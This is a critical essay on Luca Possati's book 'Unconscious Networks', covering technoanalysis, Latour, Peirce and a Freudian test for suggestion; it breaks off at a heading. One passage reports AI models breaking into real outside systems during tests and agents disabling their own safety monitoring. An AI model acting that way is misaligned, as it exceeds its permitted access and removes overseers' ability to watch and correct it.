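# Luca M. Possati's "Unconscious Networks": A Psychoanalytic Theory of Technology and AI

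## The question the book asks and how it revises "The Algorithmic Unconscious"

*Unconscious Networks* (2023) is a book on the philosophy of technology by Luca M. Possati, who worked at the Institute of Philosophy of the University of Porto when Routledge published it. The book is about the relation between people and artificial intelligence, and it draws mainly on psychoanalysis and actor-network theory, two traditions that are rarely combined. Psychoanalysis is the method and theory Sigmund Freud developed to investigate mental processes people are unaware of. Actor-network theory, associated with Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, explains events by the ties among people and things and treats both in the same terms. Possati combines the two into technoanalysis, his method for examining artifacts.

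*Unconscious Networks* asks, on the first page of its introduction, how people can communicate their values and objectives to AI. Possati calls this the problem of control. It is an instance of what computer scientists call the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people mean, which may differ from what they said. He borrows from the writer Brian Christian the image of the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures up an obedient force, gives it incomplete instructions and then cannot stop it.

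Possati had already tried to apply psychoanalysis to AI in *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021), parts of which develop his 2020 article *Algorithmic unconscious*. His main aim there was to explain why AI systems behave as they do. By 2023 he was promising to help control them, and he gave up much of the earlier theory to do so.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge explained why technologies are hard to steer. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help, because nobody can be certain enough about how a technology and a society will interact to justify a costly early intervention. He advised decision-makers to keep their choices reversible, so they could still alter a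 technology after it had spread.

Possati finds this advice inadequate for something as pervasive as AI, but he says so in a single sentence on page 4 and does not show where the advice fails. One could as easily conclude that reversible decisions are more valuable when a technology is pervasive. He does keep Collingridge's diagnosis. He reads the dilemma as being more about people's awareness of technology than about technology itself, because people make things whose effects exceed what they know. He then treats the control of AI as "a branch, or an evolution" of the dilemma.

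The fit between Collingridge's problem and the problem of misstated objectives is looser than Possati suggests. Collingridge's problem is one of timing, but a designer can misstate an objective on the first day, when the system is still easy to rewrite, and the mistake will still do damage. Both problems do involve ignorance, of a technology's effects in the first case and of one's own aims in the second, and Possati's argument depends on this similarity.

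He also uses the dilemma to place himself among existing approaches, following a classification by the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Some scholars try to anticipate a technology's effects, some try to regulate its development, and a third group studies how interacting with it changes people's practices and perceptions. Possati belongs to the third group. He assumes that solving the dilemma requires first explaining what technological development means for human identity and how technology relates to the human mind.

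### From communication to the unconscious

Since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), many writers have understood control as the problem of stopping a machine far cleverer than people from harming them. Possati instead adopts a less alarming account from two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Michael Wooldridge. Russell argues that a machine built to optimise an objective will do what people want only if the objective matches their wants, which people cannot define completely and correctly. Their preferences also change, partly because of machines. Wooldridge treats control as a problem of communication. In his example, a robot told to make sure that a house is not burgled burns the house down. The robot has carried out the instruction, but it lacks the common sense that lets a human listener fill in what the instruction left out.

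Possati sets out two conditions for controlling AI (p. 6). People must understand what they want from it, and they must know how to encode that in software. Engineers work mostly on the second condition. Possati thinks the first fails too, since people hold contradictory desires, misjudge the consequences of their choices and act under unconscious influences they do not control. Even software that captured their wishes exactly would therefore reproduce the confusion in them. He concludes that technical means alone cannot solve the problem, and that a discipline that investigates hidden wishes might help.

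This argument depends on the step from "people do not fully know what they want" to "part of the reason is unconscious" in Freud's sense. Russell's description of humanity, which Possati quotes, mentions envy, inconsistency, limited powers of computation and constant change. Most of that is ordinary human confusion, and one can accept all of it without accepting repression. Russell draws a technical conclusion from it, that machines should remain uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do. Possati could reply that behaviour is a poor guide to wishes that people hide from themselves. But he would then need to show that such wishes enter AI systems, which he only asserts in the introduction. He does openly present the claim that control has no purely technical solution as an assumption of the book (p. 1).

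### The Freudian and actor-network vocabulary

For Freud, the unconscious consists chiefly of repressed material, which must not become conscious, rather than things a person merely happens not to notice. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Possati explains repression through a letter Freud wrote to his friend Wilhelm Fliess in December 1896. In it, Freud describes the mind as a series of memory systems, each of which rewrites what the previous one recorded. When the rewriting fails, the old record survives under its old rules, and the person repeats it in action instead of remembering it.

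A drive is a bodily need that presses on the mind for satisfaction. Resistance is whatever keeps unconscious material from becoming conscious, and it can persist. An analyst may tell a patient the true origin of an illness and see no improvement because the patient both wants to recover and wants to stay ill. Possati explains on page 23 that a compulsion to repeat and an unconscious sense of guilt can sustain the illness even after the repression has gone. Suggestion is an effect produced by another person's influence, not by the truth of what that person says. It is the psychological counterpart of the placebo effect.

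An actant, a term from actor-network theory, is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens in a network. In the 2021 book, Possati quotes Latour's example of cholera among pilgrims to Mecca. A description that lists only the pilgrims and their faith will not explain what happens to them, because the microbe also affects them. An actant has a program of action, which is what it is set to bring about, and may meet a counter-program that works against it. Translation is Latour's word for the negotiation in which actants adjust their aims and roles until the network holds together.

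Possati joins the two vocabularies. He extends the concept of resistance from patients to artifacts, and he uses "unconscious network" for the interactions in a network that stay invisible and that nobody can narrate.

### The thesis of 2021

The earlier book starts from "machine behavior", a research programme that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2019. They wanted scientists to study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing them in their surroundings, because the code alone is often not enough to predict what they will do. Possati takes an example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. A system finds the poorest people in a population and sends them advertisements for student loans, on the reasonable theory that education raises incomes. But the model does not account for a recession, in which the borrowers find no work and their debts leave them poorer than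 before.

Possati adds interpretation to the observation of machines. On page 23 he calls AI a "hermeneutic space", a field in which people are always interpreting a machine's behaviour in relation to their own. He thinks psychoanalysis belongs in the study of machines because it has long experience of interpreting behaviour. He specifies that an "algorithmic unconscious" does not imply consciousness, feelings or impulses in the machine.

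To show that an unconscious can have anything to do with artifacts, he then rereads Freud and the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan through Latour. Lacan held that children between six and eighteen months old first grasp themselves as a unity when they recognise their image in a mirror. The unity is an illusion, since the child cannot yet control its body, but the sense of self grows from it. Possati describes the same scene as a network of child, mirror and surrounding objects, including the adult who holds the child up. The child can find the original of everything reflected in the mirror except one face, and concludes that the face is its own. Afterwards the child keeps the image and forgets the mirror's part in producing it. On this account, a piece of technology has helped to form the unconscious. The unconscious also shapes technology. In Lacan's version of the Oedipus complex, the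 father's prohibition diverts the child's desire for the mother into language, which Possati counts as an artifact and even calls "the first AI".

The central idea of the 2021 book is projective identification, a concept from the psychoanalysts Melanie Klein and Wilfred Bion. An infant in distress unconsciously places the unbearable feeling in its mother. If she can bear it, she returns it in a form the infant can live with. Thomas Ogden, a later analyst, divided the process into three steps. A person fantasizes about putting part of themselves into someone else, actually pressures that person to think and feel accordingly, and takes the feeling back once the other has dealt with it. Possati puts the machine in the mother's place. People split off abilities and anxieties, press the machine to simulate them, and take them back after seeing them outside themselves. He calls this "emotional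 programming", holds that it precedes every other kind of programming, and insists on page 70 that he does not mean it as a metaphor.

It is hard to see how it could be anything else. In Ogden's account, the recipient feels something, and the cure depends on the recipient bearing a feeling that the sender could not. A machine that simulates an ability has not borne any feeling. Possati answers a version of this objection by saying that identification runs at first only from people to machines, and that AI differs from an amulet or a religious symbol because it can respond usefully to what people project onto it. That explains why people project so readily onto AI, but not how AI could feel and bear what they project.

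Possati proposes to study errors, noise and bias as evidence, much as Freud studied slips of the tongue. A computing system is correct when every level, from the designer's intention down to the electrical charge, properly implements the one above. Engineers treat a mismatch between levels as a fault to remove, but Possati suspects that it can also express a failed projection within the design team. He suggests collecting all the bugs of a system while psychologists analyse the group that built it. He compares noise to what Freud called regression, a return to an earlier state. He sees harmful bias, too, as a failed projective identification. His examples include the language model GPT-2, from which researchers struggled to get texts about Muslims that did not mention violence or terrorism.

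Somebody could at least carry out Possati's proposal about bugs, which he labels a hypothesis. His claim about bias is weaker. The causes he lists on pages 88 and 89 include incomplete training data, faulty design, spurious correlations and the narrow social background of most engineers. Any of these could produce the GPT-2 result, and he gives no way to tell when an unconscious projection has also contributed.

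The fifth chapter is about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. Possati argues that researchers have modelled the work of the cerebral cortex, such as language and logic, and neglected the older parts of the brain beneath it. He recommends starting from the basic emotional states that Mark Solms and Jaak Panksepp describe. Solms works in neuropsychoanalysis, which combines Freud's theory with brain science.

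### What changes in 2023

"The Algorithmic Unconscious" (2021) took half of its general framework from Lacan, but "Unconscious Networks" (2023) drops him. Possati writes on page 27 of the new book that Lacan misunderstood Freud and that their theories are incompatible. This reflects a larger change in his view of psychoanalysis. He used to value it as an art of interpretation, but he now calls it a natural science, like biology or physics, with its own experimental method, and he complains that other writers on digital culture treat it as a theory of culture.

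Possati cites Freud's 1922 definition of psychoanalysis, which lists a procedure for investigating the mind first, a treatment second and a body of findings third. He infers that the purpose of psychoanalysis is knowledge, and that healing is a possible by-product. He argues that psychotherapy cannot be a science because therapists cannot run double-blind trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who has received the real treatment. They therefore can never tell whether a patient improved because of the therapy or through mere suggestion. Following Franco Baldini, he credits Freud with a test that addresses this problem, in which the analyst tries to undo an improvement by an opposite suggestion and trusts only what survives.

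This revision is the most important because it answers a likely objection to how the 2021 book treats bugs and bias, which is that an interpreter can find a hidden wish behind any malfunction and no fact need ever count against the finding. With a test, the interpreter could turn out to be wrong. Needing such a test puts a heavy burden on Possati, and scholars dispute whether Freud had one. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that no observation could refute psychoanalysis. Adolf Grünbaum thought that it could be refuted but that Freud had no reliable way to rule out suggestion.

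Possati also uses biosemiotics, the study of how living things produce and interpret signs. It lets him describe a drive as a sign the body makes of its own need, and so connect meaning to biology without Lacan's theory of language. He hopes it will give Freud's theory a firmer empirical basis. He takes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler the idea that technology is memory in material form. A phonograph record, for example, lets a person hear exactly the same melody again, which changes how they remember and even perceive music. Possati reasons that if artifacts store memory, some of what they store will be unconscious. He therefore has a reason to look for unconscious material in a machine even if the machine does not act like a mother.

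"Unconscious Networks" changes where Possati locates the unconscious. In 2021 he already described it as a network of human and nonhuman actors, but he focused on what passed from the minds of designers and users into the machine. In 2023 he writes that there is "no consciousness or unconscious", only certain assemblages of humans and nonhumans. Freud's ego, id and superego become parts of a collective. On this view, neither an algorithm nor, strictly speaking, its programmer has an individual unconscious.

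Possati keeps much of his earlier theory. He still relies on Latour, declines to debate whether machines are conscious, and holds that people's unconscious lives shape technology and that technology shapes them in return. He also still looks for problems in how people and machines interact, but he now distinguishes an ordinary malfunction from what he calls anti-mediation, an experience in which a technology makes people feel that their human identity is threatened.

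Possati now leaves out general AI, to which he had given a chapter, and on page 14 he calls it a dream that belongs "for the moment" to fantasy. The dream, which he takes from Wooldridge, is of a self-aware machine with the full range of human capabilities for intelligent action. His picture of AI as a set of tools for specific tasks no longer fits the leading systems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Gaps in capability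 remain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that two leading models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. None of this bears on self-awareness. Possati also claims, on page 6, that nobody can translate ethical principles into code, and supports this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The claim still looks right for short lists of rules, but developers have found another method. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which sets out principles in ordinary language, mostly as explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The results are imperfect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned after they broke into real outside systems during tests and discounted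 evidence that those systems were real. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. That looks very like the failure of communication that Possati describes, though OpenAI's tentative explanation, that an agent was too persistent in its task, doesn't involve an unconscious.

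## The mind as a network of people and things: what Possati takes from Latour and what he rejects

In 2023, Possati holds that neither a programmer nor an algorithm has an individual unconscious, so he has to explain what kind of network could have one. He starts from "Irreductions", a philosophical treatise that Latour published in French in 1984 together with his study of Louis Pasteur. Its first principle is that nothing is "by itself, either reducible or irreducible to anything else". A researcher may not assume that a microbe is really a social convention, or that a belief is really chemistry. Anyone who wants to replace one thing with another has to do the work of connecting them. The philosopher Graham Harman, whom Possati quotes on page 84, concludes that an atom is no more real than Deutsche Bank or the 1976 Winter Olympics, although the atom may last much longer.

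Callon turned this into a methodological rule that researchers must describe people and things in the same terms. Latour's study of soil science in the Amazon rainforest shows what the rule involves. The scientists put earth into a case that lets them compare samples, turn the comparison into measurements and diagrams, and publish a paper. At each step they replace one thing with another, but they can also work back from the paper to the soil. Possati calls this a "realist constructivism", because scientists construct the facts but the facts are still objective. He wants to describe psychoanalytic knowledge in the same way.

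For Latour, "whatever resists trials is real". An actant grows stronger by gaining allies, and it gains them through translation. On page 86 Possati condenses all of this into an equation:

strength = association = resistance = translations = degrees of reality

The equals signs are too strong. On the same page he writes that an actant's strength is proportional to its associations, which is a different claim, and a translation is a process, while strength is a matter of degree. Still, the equation shows why Latour attracted him, since resistance is also one of Freud's terms. Possati goes on to treat a neurosis as a set of resistances in Latour's sense, counter-programs that block a program of action. But for Latour everything real resists, including a locked door, so Possati needs another way to tell which resistances involve the unconscious.

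The book's overall framework comes from Stiegler, and Possati presents actor-network theory, biosemiotics and material engagement theory as improvements to it (p. 14). Stiegler describes technology as stored memory and as organised inorganic matter. He argues that each generation grows up among the tools of the previous one, and that over time these tools change even the human nervous system. He concludes that we should study bodily organs, artificial organs and social organisations together, because a change in one always changes the others.

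Lambros Malafouris makes a similar claim on a smaller scale in his material engagement theory. He argues that when somebody makes a stone axe, most of the thinking happens where the hand meets the stone, because the maker has no finished mental plan and keeps adjusting to how the material behaves. Possati arranges these ideas in three levels: living things exchange signs, people engage with materials, and tools accumulate memory over history. He expects to find the unconscious memory of artifacts in layers built up in this way (p. 110).

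### Stories and signs

Possati describes his project as both anti-Freudian and anti-Latourian (p. 81). He thinks Freud regarded artifacts as cold, silent objects with no part in human life. Latour rarely mentioned psychoanalysis except to mock it, but Possati's main disagreement with him is about meaning.

Latour took his model of meaning from Algirdas Julien Greimas, who looked for a grammar common to all stories. This grammar is based on a few logical relations, such as contradiction and opposition. Storytellers turn these relations into actions, and the plot typically puts a hero through three tests: the first qualifies the hero, the second decides the struggle and the third brings glory. Greimas used the word "actant" for whatever performs or undergoes an act in a story. Latour's "program of action" generalises Greimas's "narrative program". When Latour and Madeleine Akrich analyse a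 device, they write out its "script".

Possati objects that narrative is a human form, so a microbe can enter Latour's account of Pasteur only through a human spokesperson. He also thinks that Latour cannot explain how meaning arises from matter, because Latour stays at the level of narrative. Finally, he argues that some networks, the unconscious networks of his title, do not fit a story. His examples are a cell, which interprets its DNA and makes choices in its environment without a narrator, and WhatsApp, which nobody could reduce to a single narrative without missing much of it (p. 93).

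The charge of human-centredness is partly unfair. Greimas's definition of an actant, which Possati himself quotes, covers anything that acts or undergoes an act, "independently of all other determinations". In a 1992 essay, Akrich also refused to impose Greimas's ready-made categories on technical networks and wanted to accept only the links the actors themselves made. The objection about matter is better, because a theory that begins with stories presupposes storytellers and cannot explain where they came from.

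Possati replaces Greimas's grammar with the sign as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined it. A sign stands for an object and produces an interpretant, which is a further sign of the same object. A child's rash, for example, is a sign of measles. The doctor's diagnosis is its interpretant and also a new sign, which the child's school interprets by writing to other parents. The series need not end, but in practice it tends to settle into what Peirce called a habit, a regular way of responding. The definition doesn't require a human being. Peirce thought that plants form habits, and that even a stream does when it wears a bed for itself. Possati can therefore begin with the signs that pass between cells and come to language later.

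The anthropologist Eduardo Kohn had already built on Peirce in *How Forests Think* (2013), after four years of research with the Runa people of Ecuador's Upper Amazon. Kohn argues that a forest thinks because the living things in it produce and interpret signs. He holds that a wing, for example, has come to represent something about the air currents it glides on over many generations. In *On selves, forms, and forces. About Eduardo Kohn's book How Forests Think*, Latour (2014) welcomed the book as part of a movement to give nonhumans a more active role in ethnography.

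Latour also had objections, which Possati reports and answers on pages 94 to 96. He asked why anyone should describe connections as signs when "associations" would do. He complained that Kohn treats all connections as relations among selves, which is only one way of handling them. He also thought that Peirce decides too quickly what the world contains. Greimas has trouble making claims about what exists, but he allows for many kinds of account. Latour wanted a theory of signs that lets a researcher reopen the question of what the world contains.

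Some of Possati's replies are weak. He cites Peirce's many classifications of signs as proof of flexibility, but dividing signs into sixty-six classes still treats the world as made of signs. His best reply is that one can use Peirce's analysis, as biosemioticians already do, without accepting his view that reality and the action of signs are the same thing. That would answer Latour's most serious objection if Possati kept to it. But on the next page he affirms that the sign is "a real structure that arises from the organization of matter", which is the kind of claim about the world that worried Latour.

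Possati has some support for thinking that Latour's view of semiotics was narrow. In *Latour a sémiotika*, Švantner (2020) accuses Latour of methodological nationalism for favouring French theories of the sign and hardly discussing the tradition that began with Peirce. But a theory based on Peirce may still be human-centred. The anthropologist Philippe Descola criticised Kohn's book in *All too human (still)*. According to a reader's comment on syntheticzero's blog post *How Forests Think* (2015), Descola charged Kohn with hidden anthropocentrism for projecting signs onto everything nonhuman. If Descola is right, the criticism applies to Possati too.

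### The bio-collective and the dam

According to Possati, the mind is what he calls a bio-collective, an association of living actants, human and nonhuman, that holds together because its members can produce and interpret biological signs. He limits his theory to bio-collectives and does not claim that every network depends on such signs. An actant can join if it can interpret and translate the relation that connects it to the others. The network's boundaries are those of its members' umwelts. An umwelt is the world as a given organism perceives it and acts in it.

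Possati's definition mentions only living actants, but he soon includes nonliving ones, as he must if tools are to belong to the mind. He borrows Latour's example of the Atchafalaya, a river that runs lower than the Mississippi and threatens to capture its water. American military engineers built a dam to keep the two rivers apart. Possati attributes an umwelt to the rivers and the dam as well as to the engineers (pp. 98–99). He reasons that a certain kind of riverbed favours certain animals and is therefore a sign of them, and that the river makes "selections" from the material conditions it starts with.

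Giving a nonliving thing an umwelt stretches the word a long way. A riverbed can be a sign of fish to a biologist or a heron, but it does not follow that the river perceives anything. Even Peirce's stream has only a habit, which is not a perceived world. Possati answers that a nonliving thing has an umwelt in a derived sense, as a deviation or translation of the umwelts of living beings. The dam, for instance, extends the umwelt of engineers who wanted to protect the American economy. That is reasonable, but then the engineers' concerns and the dam's physical properties explain everything, and giving the dam its own umwelt adds nothing. The derived sense is also hard to reconcile with page 113, where Possati requires an artifact at the centre of a technoanalysis to produce agency and meaning autonomously. Kohn would probably have disagreed with him. According to *Selfhood beyond the Species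 Boundary*, he objects to how some work on humans and nonhumans flattens the distinction between selves and objects.

Possati is more careful about apps. He writes that WhatsApp is not in itself a bio-collective but can become part of one if it meets the conditions for admission (p. 98). He does not explain how to tell whether it does, and few things would fail to meet those conditions if a river meets them.

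### From a bodily need to a wooden reel

Possati builds his model of the mind from the body up (pp. 104–108). An organic stimulus is a sign of the body's state in its environment. The stimulus produces a drive, which interprets it and aims at satisfaction. When an obstacle blocks the drive, the drive produces a new sign, which is another way to reach its goal. That sign produces others until one way becomes a habit. Possati matches these steps to four stages Callon identified in how networks form.

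| Callon's stage | In a network | In the mind, for Possati |
|---|---|---|
| Problematization | A leading actant defines a problem and decides which others it needs | A drive meets an obstacle to its satisfaction |
| Interessement | The leading actant negotiates to get the others to accept roles | The drive produces a new sign, which offers another form of satisfaction |
| Enrolment | The others accept their roles | The new sign selects further signs and excludes others |
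| Mobilization | Some actants come to speak for the rest | The series of signs settles into a habit |

The ego consists of the programs of action that have established themselves. The id consists of the counter-programs and the resistances not yet overcome, and it keeps pressing on the ego's borders. In Possati's example, a child's program is to love its mother, and the father imposes a counter-program. The child develops a neurosis if it cannot find a way around the counter-program. The analyst's interpretations then enter the network as new actants and may help the child find one.

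On page 106 Possati says he describes all this without concepts such as "intentionality" or "internal representation". But a drive that has a goal and looks for the means to reach it is intentional in the usual philosophical sense, since it is directed at something, and by page 114 he describes the members of the network as having intentionality. The model does give him a place for objects, because if a drive moves towards satisfaction through a series of signs, some of those signs can be things. He mentions the blanket or teddy bear that, according to the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, helps a small child cope with separation from its mother.

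Possati's main example comes from Freud's *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*. Freud's grandson often threw small objects into a corner with a long "o-o-o-o". One day Freud watched him throw a wooden reel on a string over the edge of his curtained cot. The boy made the same sound as the reel disappeared, then pulled it out by the string with a joyful "Da!" ("Here!"). Freud connected the game with the boy's ability to let his mother leave. Possati argues that the reel contributed to this ability because its physical properties let the boy postpone satisfaction and tolerate the loss, and so shaped the drive itself. In his conclusion he calls the reel an active part of the child's unconscious (pp. 240–241). He also thinks it expressed a deeper drive, the compulsion to repeat (p. 112).

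Freud's description supports the claim about loss better than the claim about repetition. The string let the boy bring the toy back, and the return plainly gave him more pleasure than the disappearance. Yet he often repeated only the disappearance, which he could do with any toy and had already been doing by throwing his other toys away. This repetition puzzled Freud and led him to look for something beyond the pleasure principle.

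Even if the reel shaped the boy's drive, it may not have been part of his mind. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa distinguish between a tool that supports thinking and a part of the thinking itself. Typing a note into a phone helps someone remember, but the phone itself does no remembering. Possati replies, following Malafouris, that the phone not only stores information but also reorganises how its owner remembers and introduces new operations (pp. 109–110). He grants that brains and phones remember in completely different ways, but holds that memory arises from the interaction between them.

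But reorganising something still means acting on it from outside. A piano teacher may permanently change how a pupil remembers music without becoming part of the pupil's memory. Possati might count the teacher as part of the pupil's mind too, since his networks include people, but then he would need a clear account of where a mind stops, which the umwelt of a river does not provide. He could instead make the weaker claim that phones and chatbots change what people remember and want. If they do, that is reason enough to investigate them, whether or not they are parts of anyone's mind.

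### The new unconscious

Possati redefines the unconscious (pp. 114-115) as the part of the bio-collective that does not translate into human symbolic structures, together with the part of an artifact's layered memory that consciousness cannot reach. On this definition, Freud's unconscious is only a small part of the whole.

The new definition covers much that Freud would have excluded. Chemical signals between cells, for example, count as unconscious because they do not translate into human language, even though nobody repressed them. Possati tries to preserve the connection with repression by defining the repressed as the points where a network resists translation (p. 241). But something may fail to translate only because no one has found the words for it. A fault in an AI system that its engineers do not yet understand could count as unconscious under this definition, whether or not anyone's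 wish lay behind it.

### Software and the planet

In chapter 5 Possati argues that software, too, makes signs. He discusses the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Possati thinks that describing computation as input and output leaves something out. Flow diagrams, programming languages, compilers and machine code come between an algorithm and the electrical signals in a computer, and each expresses the same procedure in another form. This fits Peirce's chain of interpretants well. Possati adds that nobody who opens a laptop will find the function of its fan, because the function depends on the right temperature, which is absent (p. 198). He concludes that computation produces meanings rather than presupposing them. His examples do not prove this, since people designed both the programming languages and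 the fan, and the meaning could have come from them.

He also claims too much about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop. Possati accepts Turing's proof that no general algorithm can solve it, but says that one can solve it "in a pragmatic way" by analysing the program's resources and environment (p. 188). One can often tell whether a particular program will stop, and in principle one can tell for any program on a machine with limited memory, but these are easier problems than the one Turing proved unsolvable.

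In Chapter 7, Possati extends the theory to the whole planet and turns against Stiegler. He objects that Stiegler ties technology to the origin of human beings and reduces animal behaviour to a genetic program, although animals can anticipate events and great apes make tools. He prefers Jacques Derrida's concept of *différance*, a process of differing and deferring that runs through all life, because it makes technology a development of life rather than a break with it. He then discusses "The Stack", the theorist Benjamin Bratton's name for worldwide computing as a single structure with six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User.

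Possati contrasts The Stack with Gaia, the name that James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis gave to the Earth as a living whole. He calls Gaia the unconscious of The Stack because computing depends on the planet and also meets resistance from it. Computers do need the planet's minerals and energy, but "repressed" is an odd word for something that scientists measure so closely, much of it with computers. Possati himself quotes Bratton's remark that knowledge of climate change is "an epistemological accomplishment of planetary-scale computation" (p. 235).

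## Technoanalysis: a test meant to separate real disturbances from projections

Possati's enlarged unconscious covers so much that he needs a way to tell whether a disturbance between people and machines comes from the machine or from people's ideas about it. In his first chapter, he adopts the clinical test for suggestion that he credits to Freud and that Baldini (2020) sets out in detail in *Nuove considerazioni sul metodo freudiano e in generale sull'architettura empirico-razionale della metapsicologia*. In the third chapter, he tries to apply the test to artifacts.

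### The test in the consulting room

An analyst listens to a patient and then offers what Freud called a construction, a hypothesis about a forgotten part of the patient's past. In Freud's example, the patient thought he had his mother to himself until a second child arrived, and his feelings towards her were mixed from then on. After hearing a construction, the patient may get better, get worse or stay the same. But the hypothesis comes with the analyst's authority and perhaps with unconscious hopes, so even a false one may make the patient feel better.

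Baldini therefore sorts hypotheses by whether they are true and whether they carry a suggestion.

| Hypothesis | Effect on the patient | After an opposite suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| False, without suggestion | No change | Nothing to test |
| True, without suggestion | Better or worse | Improvement survives if the hypothesis is complete, but may vanish if it is only a sketch |
| False, with suggestion | Better | Improvement vanishes |
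| True, with suggestion | Better | The suggested part vanishes and the effect of the truth may remain |

In this scheme, no change means that the hypothesis was false, and worsening means that it was true but unwelcome to the patient. Only improvement is ambiguous, because three of the four types can produce it. Baldini's rule, the "standard epistemic module", requires the analyst to try to undo every improvement with a direct negative suggestion, such as "You will get worse!" If the improvement survives, the analyst may credit the hypothesis. If it vanishes, the analyst learns much less, since the improvement may have come from suggestion or from a true hypothesis that still needed work. Baldini claims only that the test separates the certain from the uncertain, not the true from the false.

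Possati departs from Baldini's version in one detail. He says the test eliminates hypotheses that are both true and suggestive (p. 39). Baldini's version makes more sense, because a true hypothesis should not lose its effect just because the analyst put it too forcefully.

Both writers base the test on one of Freud's introductory lectures. In it, Freud said that analysts treat early successes as obstacles and keep destroying them by dissolving the transference, the feelings and expectations a patient carries over onto the analyst. Baldini concedes that this passage is only about the patient's self-suggestion, but he chooses to extend it to the analyst's suggestions. Freud was describing how to analyse a patient's attachment and did not tell analysts to predict a relapse.

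### Grünbaum's objection and the reply

Grünbaum set out his doubts about Freud's evidence in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer had found that hysterical symptoms disappeared when patients recovered repressed memories, and concluded that these memories caused the symptoms. Grünbaum argued that they had not ruled out a placebo effect as the reason the patients improved.

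Baldini first replied to the objection in 1998 and was already treating it as refuted in *Who's the Author of Freud's Works?* (2000). Possati calls it "completely wrong" (p. 42). Both think the negative suggestion filters out the placebo effect.

That works only if opposite suggestions cancel exactly. Baldini infers that they do from hypnosis, since the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot could make symptoms disappear and also bring them back. But this shows only that suggestion works in both directions, not that it is equally strong in both. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects in healthy individuals*, found a difference in an experiment on pain. A nocebo effect is the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect. If the same holds in analysis, the test will destroy some genuine improvements, which Baldini can accept because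 he already treats a lost improvement as inconclusive. It is worse for him if encouragement has the stronger effect. After months of it, one discouraging remark may not affect a patient much, and the analyst would then mistake an improvement that came from suggestion for an effect of truth.

Ceschi (2020), in *Riflessioni epistemologiche su alcuni aspetti del metodo freudiano*, puts the method into equations. She lists as properties of her variables that opposite suggestions cancel out and that a negative suggestion has no effect on a true and complete hypothesis. From these she derives that an improvement survives only if the hypothesis was true and complete. The derivation is valid, but she assumes what a sceptic would want to see tested.

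Baldini also assumes that an analyst's unintended suggestions can only help, reasoning that analysts who harmed their patients would damage their own reputations. But the test itself depends on suggestion being able to make people worse, and people can do harm this way without wanting to. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, patients who receive placebos in clinical trials often report the side effects of the real drug, which researchers attribute to the warnings given when patients consent. The symptoms can be serious. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* mentions pain, nausea, itch and fatigue. An analyst who warns that the truth will be painful could therefore make a patient worse with a false hypothesis. Yet Possati writes that when a patient gets worse the analyst "automatically knows" that the hypothesis was true (p. 37).

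I think self-suggestion is the biggest gap.

The test targets only suggestions that come from the analyst. Baldini counts the patient's own expectations as part of the illness, which the analyst should interpret and eventually dissolve. But as Baldini himself says, a placebo works through the expectations of the person who takes it. A patient with great faith in analysis might ignore the discouraging remark and stay well, whatever happened in childhood, in which case Grünbaum's objection would still stand.

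### The logic

Possati argues that the test has a rigorous logical structure (pp. 40–42). It begins with the closed-world assumption, used in databases, that any statement not known to be true is false. In Ceschi's example, a database that contains only the fact that dolphins are mammals returns "no" when asked whether humans are mammals. Under a related rule, negation as failure, a program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. Likewise, the analyst, who cannot yet show that real and suggested improvements differ, denies that they do and applies the negative suggestion to all of them.

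The last step is *consequentia mirabilis*, the "admirable consequence":

(¬A → A) → A

If the denial of A implies A, then A is true. This formula is valid because if A were false, its denial would be true, and A would follow. Possati's example is "There is no truth", which would be a truth if it were true. In the test, A is the claim that the analyst can tell real improvements from ones produced by suggestion. The analyst denies A by trying to undo every improvement. Some improvements survive, so the analyst can tell the two kinds apart.

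But the formula yields A only if ¬A implies A, and the assumption that improvements are indistinguishable does not imply that they are distinguishable. To find out whether they are, the analyst has to say something to a patient and see what happens. Baldini calls "You will get worse!" the operational equivalent of a logical negation, but a patient can disbelieve the remark or be upset by it, and a logical negation has no such effects.

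Without the formula, the test is an ordinary experiment. If suggestion alone had caused the improvement, an equally strong opposite suggestion should have removed it. The improvement lasted, so something else must have helped. That inference is reasonable, but the other cause could be a new job or the passage of time. The closed-world assumption excludes such causes without any investigation. Ceschi tries to justify the exclusion by arguing that studies of spontaneous recovery from neurosis used vague definitions and poor measurements. Even if she is right about those studies, each analyst would still have to rule out other causes for each patient.

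### Mediation and anti-mediation

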